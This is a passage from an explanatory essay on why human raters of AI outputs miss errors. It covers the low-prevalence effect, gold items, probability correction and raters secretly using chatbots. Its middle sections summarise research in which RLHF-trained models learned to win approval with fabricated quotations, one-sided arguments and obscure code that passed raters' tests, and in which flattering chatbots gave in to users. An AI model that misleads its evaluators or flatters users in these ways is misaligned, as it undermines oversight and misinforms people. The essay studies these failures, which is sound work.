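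Habit may be one reason people miss rare targets. Someone who has pressed "no target" a hundred times may press it again before they have finished looking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people caught many of these errors when they could correct their last response. An undo button might therefore help raters who can't return to an earlier answer.

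Habit is a less convincing explanation for radiologists, who decide whether to recall a patient and mark where the problem is. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening queue, which raised the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the queue, and six of them later read all 100 added cases in a laboratory session.

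| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital queue, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital missed. The difference in false alarms wasn't statistically significant, but its direction fits a stricter threshold in the hospital.

Differences between the two settings besides how common cancer was, such as interruptions or the pace of work, could have contributed to the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain it, because doctors should try harder with patients who seem real. The evidence is still unusually good, because professionals read cases with known answers during their normal work. They had agreed to take part in a study, but nobody told them which cases were tests unless they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

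*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people's thresholds stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but didn't reliably change their discrimination. The size of the shift didn't differ reliably between professionals and novices. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

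### How a stricter threshold increases misses

A stricter threshold for flagging outputs can double the number of harmful ones that raters miss while making the raters look more accurate. The columns below show raters with a d′ of about 2.5 who review 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first column uses the 80% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate from earlier examples. In the second, the same raters must be more suspicious of an output before they flag it. In the third, they flag an output only if it is more likely to be harmful than not.

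| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold | Flag only if probably harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 28% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs missed | 200 | 400 | About 720 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | About 1,290 | About 100 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The third column follows from the base rate. Acceptable outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a given level of suspicion must be 99 times as common among harmful outputs as among acceptable ones before the odds are even. With the bell curves of signal detection theory, this level lies

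d′ / 2 + ln(99) / d′ = 1.25 + 1.84 ≈ 3.1

standard deviations above the centre of the curve for acceptable outputs. Only 28% of harmful outputs cause that much suspicion.

No other threshold would give these raters a higher share of correct judgements. Evans and colleagues therefore describe the low-prevalence effect as probably adaptive in most natural circumstances. It becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A vendor that pays a bonus for overall accuracy when only 1% of its gold items are harmful rewards raters for missing most of the harmful items.

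The rarity of a target may also affect how long people look for it. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which a searcher has one threshold for identifying a target and another for giving up. A rater who has found no false claims all morning might check two claims in the next answer instead of five. The effect would be similar to that of a shorter time limit, even though the rater had plenty of time.

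Some kinds of target can be much rarer than targets overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. But if rarity caused even part of the gap, raters who are alert to insults could still overlook a type of dangerous instruction they see once a year.

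### The role of feedback

People who never learn whether they were right may not show the low-prevalence effect at all. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter threshold was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every item than when they got none. Each time feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, people probably expect more strongly that the next item will be fine too.

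Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested this on a larger scale. 803 participants judged whether skin lesions were cancerous on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete to label medical images. With feedback, they set a stricter threshold for calling a lesion cancerous when 20% of the lesions were cancerous than when 50% were. Without feedback, the difference disappeared. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also reports that people given feedback set a stricter threshold when cancerous blood cells are rare.

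In some tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect. Wolfe describes an experiment in which people judged whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. When the experimenters showed fewer blue dots, people called more of the ambiguous ones blue. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change, and it is less reliable than the low-prevalence effect.

### From pictures to AI outputs

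No experiment seems to have varied the share of harmful chatbot answers and measured how many of them raters miss, so the size of the low-prevalence effect in this work is unknown. Studies have found the effect in tasks involving baggage, mammograms, blood cells, faces and road hazards. It seems to come from people's expectations, and raters of chatbot answers have expectations too. But their task differs, because finding a false claim requires reading and often knowledge, and "harmful advice" is less clearly defined than a knife in a picture.

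The effect probably depends on how a vendor uses its gold items. If nearly all the gold items are acceptable and raters learn immediately whether they got each one right, they are working under the conditions that produce the strongest effect with pictures. If they get no feedback, they may keep the same thresholds, or they may start flagging milder outputs when serious harm becomes rarer. In the second case, a developer could underestimate how much safer its model had become.

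The closest evidence about AI outputs comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants had just seen an AI agent fail visibly. When the next task contained a defect with no visible failure, they resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. This pattern would fit a recent failure making people suspicious and a single success reassuring them, but the numbers are small and the paper calls the evidence only suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so a vendor couldn't use their confidence to identify the missed cases.

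Content moderation should be a better comparison than medical images, because moderators, like raters of AI outputs, read large amounts of mostly harmless text. Some of the queues that Google's content moderators review are mostly acceptable posts, according to *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024). But the paper is about how language models could help with these queues, and it doesn't establish whether moderators miss more harmful posts when such posts are rare.

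### Adding known harmful items

The most direct remedy is to insert known examples of harmful items so that they are less rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs who looked for cancerous blood cells. It also reanalysed an earlier laboratory experiment in which students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one.

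In the DiagnosUs experiment, a third of the images were gold items with immediate feedback. The app's users were randomly assigned to see cancerous cells in either 20% or 50% of these gold items. For both groups, 20% of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells.

When 20% of the cells in both streams were cancerous, individual participants missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Participants given balanced gold items missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. A more lenient threshold would produce the same pattern, so a vendor that uses balanced gold items has to accept more false alarms to catch more harm.

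The improvement may have come partly from incentives. Participants who gave yes-or-no answers competed for prizes based on their accuracy on the gold items. When half of these were cancerous, a strict threshold for calling an item cancerous would have lowered their chance of winning. A vendor that inserts balanced gold items but pays per item might therefore see a smaller benefit.

Adding known harmful outputs also creates a lot of extra work when harm is very rare. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a vendor would have to add ten known harmful ones to every 100 outputs to raise the share to 10%. To reach 50%, it would have to add 98, almost doubling the number of outputs to rate.

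Inserting test cases isn't necessarily better than having a second person check the work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases didn't improve the hit rate over double screening.

A vendor may not need to insert items all day. In Wolfe's skin-lesion experiment, judging a block of 80 images with feedback, half showing cancer, made people more willing to flag images in their next block. The effect was small to moderate, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. It was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and it didn't depend significantly on the delay between blocks. It looks much more durable than the suspicion in *Looks Fine to Me*, perhaps because participants judged 80 images with feedback instead of seeing one failure.

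Balanced gold items are a problem for measurement because they don't resemble ordinary work. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping one set with the same base rate as the real outputs to measure performance, and another with more positive items for training.

### Asking for probabilities

Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for the probability that each cell was cancerous, instead of a yes or no. A rater who thinks there is a 40% chance of cancer would normally answer "no", which hides the doubt. A probability records that doubt, so the researchers can correct the estimate afterwards.

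They used gold items to estimate how far people's probabilities were from the truth, then adjusted each probability p to a new value q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here α controls how extreme the probabilities become, and β moves them all up or down. In the experiment, groups of participants gave some images an average probability of cancer between 29% and 43%, but about 75% of those images showed cancer. Raising these probabilities above 50% turned many misses into hits.

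The results below are for participants whose gold items had the same 20% base rate as the ordinary images. Each group had nine people.

| Method | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no correction | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Individuals, each person's probabilities corrected | About 60% | About 3% |
| Group, yes-or-no answers | 28% | Under 3% |
| Group, individual probabilities and group average corrected | About 9% | About 3% |

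Correcting each person's probabilities separately made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that one person sees too few gold items for a stable correction. The correction to the group's average could use everyone's gold items, and it produced the best result.

A 9% miss rate with 3% false alarms is impressive, but the circumstances were favourable. In this condition, 116 gold images showed cancerous cells, a fifth of the gold set. If only 1% of a gold set that size were harmful, it would contain about six harmful outputs, too few to estimate the correction reliably. Epping and colleagues also warn that rarity may affect people differently in content moderation.

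### Feedback, rewards and filters

Experimenters have also changed people's thresholds by misleading them about their errors. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback after each block exaggerated the number of misses, and participants became too willing to flag images, reversing the usual effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also supports false feedback, along with raising people's interest in the task.

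False feedback is risky for raters of AI outputs because telling them they missed harm in a harmless answer could teach them the wrong rule. A vendor could get some of the same benefit honestly by showing raters the real harmful outputs they missed.

Rewards can also reduce the low-prevalence effect, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found. For raters of AI outputs, this would mean paying extra for catching known harmful outputs. The vendor would also need to penalise false alarms, since otherwise a rater could collect every bonus by flagging everything.

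A language model could also filter out many of the harmless outputs before people see them. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* proposes this for queues that are mostly acceptable, so that moderators spend more of their time on likely violations. The proposal aims to save labour, but it would also make harmful items more common in the human queue.

Suppose a filter applied to the 100,000 outputs passes on 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,900 of the 99,000 acceptable ones. Raters would then see 10,850 outputs, of which about 9% are harmful. They would never see the other 50 harmful outputs. If they would have caught 60% of the harmful outputs without the filter, they would need to catch more than 63% of the remaining 950 to catch more in total. They might well do so, because the same number of raters would have about nine times as long for each output.

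## Wrong answers that look right

Raters can start missing more errors even if they stay just as careful, because training changes the outputs they judge. During RLHF, raters mark down answers with errors they notice, and training makes errors of that kind rarer. An answer with an error they overlook can be rated as highly as a correct one, so training doesn't remove the error. If the error also makes the answer more convincing, as an invented statistic might, training makes it more common.

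Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 80 with obvious errors and 20 with hidden ones. Raters accept 10% of the answers with obvious errors and 70% of those with hidden ones. The table shows two possible effects of training:

| | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | Wrong answers accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 22 | 22% |
| Training corrects most obvious errors | 10 | 20 | 15 | 50% |
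| Training replaces obvious errors with hidden ones | 20 | 80 | 58 | 58% |

The miss rate more than doubles in both cases, though the raters are exactly as good as before. If training corrects the model's obvious errors, the model improves and raters miss fewer wrong answers in total, despite the higher miss rate. If training replaces obvious errors with hidden ones, raters miss more than twice as many. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong answers the model gives.

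Gold items taken from the older model's answers would reveal neither change, because raters would still catch 78% of those errors.

### Ratings before and after RLHF

The best-known test of this argument is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged the outputs of two language models before and after RLHF. Each model had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2024.

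One model answered questions from QuALITY, the reading test with long texts, and wrote an argument for each answer it chose. The researchers had reduced the choices to two per question. The other model wrote Python programs for problems in APPS, a set of coding challenges with an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

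Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two separate ways, using different reward models. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbot answers. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They did this to imitate raters in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

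The reading raters were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

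These raters had passed a trial that removed 10 of the 45 people hired for reading and 10 of the 20 hired for programming, for reasons such as low accuracy, blind agreement with the model or carelessness. The reading raters also had an incentive to be accurate, since a correct judgement paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50.

| Task and source of the reward | Ratings that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Rise in approval |
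|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues call a miss a "false positive". The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from the trained model solving the easier questions and leaving the hard ones. Raters approved more outputs after RLHF, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first reading experiment, raters made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

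Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible raters didn't cause the result. Laziness doesn't explain it either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests. The reading raters used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, which also suggests that the time limit was holding them back.

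In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct outputs. The models then gave more correct outputs, and misses rose much less than when the reward imitated raters. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the increase in misses.

### How the wrong outputs convinced people

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments often supported one answer and then the other, which raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments kept to one answer and supported it better. Its argument on a question about open-access publishing included made-up quotations full of economic estimates, and one persuaded rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Other arguments quoted real lines that didn't support the answer, or contained a false step in otherwise orderly reasoning. Raters also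 accepted more of the wrong answers with complete confidence.

Before RLHF, the programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, they could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. One of these programs passed all its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

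RLHF also made the incorrect programs harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the named blocks that divide a program into parts. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this requires a model to intend to mislead anyone. Training only has to make whatever earned approval more common.

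A developer who checks the model by reading a few examples may be fooled in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. It identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

### Objections to the experiment

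Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and argued that the reading experiments weren't a fair example of RLHF. The training software had cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. Without the relevant text, the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model hadn't been given the story, so it couldn't check the facts and could only favour arguments that sounded good.

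Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena ratings, but gave both models the whole story. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% this time, but had stayed at about 50% during the original training.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. Yet when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The choice of model or the order of reasoning must therefore have mattered too. They also didn't have people rate the new answers, so they can't say whether the wrong ones had become more convincing.

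*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that popular training software often cuts long texts short, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. The reply is partly convincing, because Google told Bard's raters in 2023 that they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check, and a reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about truth. But even a hurried rater catches some false claims, so a reward model that never sees the source is an extreme case.

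People did accept more wrong answers after RLHF, and the critique doesn't invalidate those measurements. It does cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce such persuasive wrong answers to reading questions, and the true effect is probably smaller than the published one.

Missing text affected the programming experiment less, although the software cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. A bigger weakness is that the reward came from passing easy tests and raters then judged the programs with easy tests, so some of the result was almost guaranteed. However, the reward correlated with raters' judgements (0.59) nearly as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

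The percentages in the table are also out of date. Current models are much larger and would answer many more of these questions correctly. Their remaining errors may be harder to spot, but nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the study with a recent model. Chandna and colleagues accept the underlying argument and add that training on users' feedback has already given production systems an incentive to mislead. They doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how much this happens with paid raters.

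### Confident answers

Wen and colleagues changed the whole training process. Other studies change one feature of an answer at a time, which makes it easier to see what raters respond to.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo told language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid this instruction from the crowd workers who marked factual errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The last column, calculated from their figures, assumes that every error the crowd marked was real, so the true hit rates were probably lower.

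| Style of answer | Crowd marked as factually wrong | Researchers marked as factually wrong | Highest plausible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but the crowd marked fewer than a third as many in them. The exact hit rates are uncertain because the 300 checked outputs covered five styles, about 60 each, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to check. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. Asking for simple or complex language made little difference to how often the crowd marked errors.

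Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for seven kinds of error. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which implies that raters spent a little under three minutes on each pair. With so little time, many probably judged answers by how true they sounded.

Raters' general impression of an answer also seems to affect how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues paired some questions with answers to different questions. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although an off-topic answer can still be true. If raters look harder for errors when an answer seems bad, they probably miss more of them when it seems good.

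Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such scores would tend to make a model more assertive and its errors harder to notice. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, showed some sign of this. It sounded more assertive than one competitor at the same level of quality, but the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

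*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating several language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. Citations should make an answer easier to check, but they make errors harder to notice if raters count the citations without opening them.

### Long answers

Raters can miss an error in a long answer because it contains more claims than they have time to check. They may also like the extra length. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive.

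Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested error detection more directly by asking 24 professionals whether each of 15 AI-written answers to reasoning questions was correct. Seven of the answers followed sound reasoning with a wrong conclusion, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. The discrimination figures are calculated from the published estimates.

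| Length of answer | Wrong answers flagged (hit rate) | Correct answers flagged (false alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

People did best with medium-length answers. With short ones, they flagged wrong answers slightly less often than correct ones. But only seven answers were wrong, two or three of each length, so one unusually tricky question could have produced much of the difference. The uncertainty ranges for how often people flagged wrong answers are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

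The longest answer was 150 words. A chatbot's research report may be dozens of times longer, so the experiment can't show what happens at that length. Its more reliable finding is that professionals earning $70 an hour accepted many wrong conclusions even when the correct reasoning was directly above them.

### Flattering answers

Flattery clearly raises people's ratings of AI answers, but there is less evidence about how it affects their ability to spot errors. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of answers that affirmed their views and behaviour 9% higher than that of answers that didn't. They also had more confidence in the flattering model's reliability.

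*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same chatbot that differed only in their hidden instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. In separate studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

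These people weren't looking for errors, and they never saw the conversations in which the flattering chatbot gave in. The study therefore shows that people can approve more of a less accurate chatbot, but not that flattery stops them from noticing a particular mistake. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment that comes closer to showing that, in which flattering help with a technical task made it harder for users to correct their misconceptions.

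More flattery doesn't always win more approval. The most flattering chatbot got no higher ratings than the one with no special instructions, which already agreed with users often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as answers went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell as they became strongly flattering. Training for approval would therefore be more likely to produce a mildly agreeable model than a fawning one, and mild agreement is harder to notice.

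The effect may also be weaker for paid raters. A contractor on Project Lily reads somebody else's conversation, so any flattery is aimed at another person. Flattery is more likely to sway users who rate their own chats, as on Chatbot Arena.

### Whether expertise or more time helps

More knowledgeable raters should catch more of the hidden errors, but experts still miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct assessments, a d′ of about 1.1. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Errors that remain after an AI is trained to win raters' approval might be harder to catch than these planted ones.

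Raters who know the field may still miss errors if the output uses unfamiliar methods. Business professionals in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) struggled to find serious flaws in AI-written data analyses, even though many of the flaws could be spotted without technical knowledge. Overconfidence is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had warned them that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to look for some, and paid them for any they found. They seem to have had trouble following the analysis well enough to apply what they knew.

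Extra time helps only if raters use it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people without specialist training judged an AI's answers about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. One group was allowed to spend more than 20 minutes on research, but few did. The rest may have already felt sure, or not known what else to look up.

Extra time should help more when the answer is in a document the rater can read. The correct answers in QuALITY come from several people who read the passages without a time limit, so careful readers can find them. But those readers hadn't first seen a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also didn't test longer time limits or raters of different ability.

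Better raters can also miss more errors as a model changes. In the earlier example, generalists missed 22 wrong answers before the model's training and 58 afterward, because the training replaced obvious errors with hidden ones. Specialists who accepted only 40% of the hidden errors would miss 34 after the training, which is fewer than 58 but still more than the generalists missed before it. If the developer then trained the model on the specialists' ratings, the errors they caught would become rarer, but those they overlooked would remain.

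Expertise and time therefore reduce the number of errors that raters approve, but training still rewards the errors they miss. Rewarding correctness instead of approval prevents this, as it did in a further experiment by Wen and colleagues. A developer can check whether a program is correct by running a full set of tests. Most advice about heart failure has no equivalent test, so the reward still depends on what a rater notices.

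## When raters use AI to do the rating

A rater who has five minutes to check a page of medical claims can paste the page into a chatbot and ask which claims are wrong. Some raters do this against the rules. On other projects, the organisers supply AI suggestions, or have a language model do the rating and people check its work. The ratings may get better or worse, but they are no longer purely human judgements, and a developer can only account for this if it knows that AI was used.

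### Hidden use

Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox in September 2026 said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happens all the time, and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models.

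The contractors who check raters' work for AI use look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They also may not use AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, for their own reviews. They must judge the overall pattern and not tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide their AI use. Reviewers who are unsure post examples in Slack channels, where colleagues usually answer that AI wrote them, according to one contractor.

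Reviewers may be good at spotting AI-written comments. In a test by Russell and colleagues, frequent ChatGPT users recognised AI-written articles with few mistakes. But a rater's comment is much shorter than an article, and reviewers who never learn whether their suspicions were correct can't improve with practice. Reviewers also have little to inspect if a rater copies a chatbot's choice between two answers but writes the comment unaided.

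HuffPost Greece summarises New Scientist interviews with people who produce conversations and tests for AI training. One worker, "Alice", said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against using AI, but she didn't think any of the companies could stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid its usual style, and believes that only the most careless people get caught. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did. His employer's software took screenshots at random, which sometimes showed ChatGPT open in another tab.

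"Carol" began by asking a language model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through the model. She was trying to avoid mistakes, unlike the contractor who told Cox about choosing bad answers on purpose to sabotage training. A vendor that threatens to dismiss people for mistakes may therefore encourage some of them to use AI, even if it also threatens to dismiss them for that.

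### How common it is

None of these workers could know how many of their colleagues use AI. The best-known estimate dates from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk to write summaries. According to *Some crowdworkers are using ChatGPT to generate data*, a news account of the study, 44 workers wrote 46 summaries. A classifier gave 21 of them at least a 50% chance of being ChatGPT's work, and 15 at least a 98% chance.

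The estimate is between 33% and 46%, depending on how sure the classifier has to be. Even if the classifier made no mistakes, sampling error would widen the range to 19% to 60%. The researchers also tracked keystrokes and found copying and pasting in 41 of the 46 summaries, but this doesn't prove that people used AI, because they may have pasted a phrase from the source or a draft of their own.

Summarising is laborious for a person and easy for a language model, so the temptation to use one was unusually strong. Someone choosing the warmer of two short replies would save almost no effort by asking a chatbot. But many projects also require raters to explain each choice in writing, which is much more like summarising. A vendor that asks for explanations to make raters think may therefore encourage them to use AI.

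Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers more reassuring research by Prolific, the website for paid studies. Prolific had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and its own AI agent each complete a survey 25 times, and concluded that chatbots haven't yet infiltrated online survey data. The human participants all had high approval ratings, so the result may not apply to people Prolific knows less well.

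Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose study found that chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and said that nobody can verify it, because Prolific hasn't let outside researchers use its authenticity checker. Until it does, the result is weak evidence even about Prolific's own participants. Raters who work many hours a week also have more to gain from a shortcut than someone answering a single survey.

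*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveys researchers who have run crowdsourcing studies. It asks which signs made them suspect AI use, which detection tools they tried, how reliable the tools were, and whether they used AI to fill in the survey itself. Researchers can only report the AI use they noticed, so the survey would miss anyone as careful as Alice. Its questions about experience are only for researchers who collected free-text answers, so they don't cover plain choices between two outputs.

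No one seems to have published an estimate of how often vendors' raters use AI, so the share of AI-assisted ratings in developers' training data is unknown.

### What a copied rating costs

A language model can rate an answer for much less than a person costs. Developers still pay people partly because they make different mistakes than models do. Suppose a model screens 100 wrong answers and accepts 30, and human raters then check those 30. If the raters also miss 30% of wrong answers, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they accept nine. If they instead ask the same model and copy its verdicts, they accept all 30, and the developer wrongly believes the answers were checked twice independently.

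The usual measurements won't detect raters who copy a language model's answers. Copying raises agreement between raters, and those who copy will pass gold items with obvious answers, since those are easy for a language model. Dawid and Skene's method also fails here, as it does whenever raters make the same mistakes.

Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that models trained on AI-generated material can deteriorate badly, but that this probably doesn't happen in practice. HuffPost Greece reports that he thinks even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. That may be true of text that a model learns to imitate, but it is less likely to hold for ratings. If nine raters in ten consult a model that misses some kind of false claim, a reward model trained on all ten raters' choices will mostly learn to miss it too, even if the tenth rater catches it.

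A tired rater who would otherwise have guessed may be more accurate if they copy a good model's rating. But the developer would then be paying human rates for the model's ratings, without knowing which ones to discount.

### Checking suggested labels

Some projects give raters a suggested label and ask them to correct it if necessary. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 is one of three categories of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants had to decide whether the figure was correct.

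The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand and knew the right answers from an earlier expert annotation. They counted only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers, and about 77% of figures that belonged to a different year or scope. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions, even though these appeared at the bottom of every screen.

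The 31% seems to come from a single table, so it is a poor estimate for such errors in general. Results from another table suggest that the problem was a lack of knowledge rather than too much trust in the AI. The AI's suggested figure was correct, but participants had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity to see why. Only 21% judged it correctly, so most rejected a suggestion they should have accepted. Beck and colleagues' experiment also had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions caused any of the misses.

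Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong. They corrected fewer suggestions than the others did, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms, as if the extra work had made them more reluctant to call a suggestion wrong. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and another supply the correction, so that flagging an error makes no extra work for the first group. This would matter most where missed errors are the main concern.

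Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues consider attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. But four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured people inclined to reject them. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong, the sceptics might be less accurate than everyone else.

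A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because few people expected to win it. Starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones also made no clear difference. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, people seemed more suspicious just after an AI agent had failed, but Beck and colleagues tested far more people.

The total time people spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), and they spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. But when the researchers divided participants into quarters by time and adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, slower people were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms. A few participants who left the page open could have hidden this pattern in the simple correlation. The researchers didn't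 assign anyone to work slowly, so the result doesn't show that more time would have helped the fast participants.

### Suggestions on matters of interpretation

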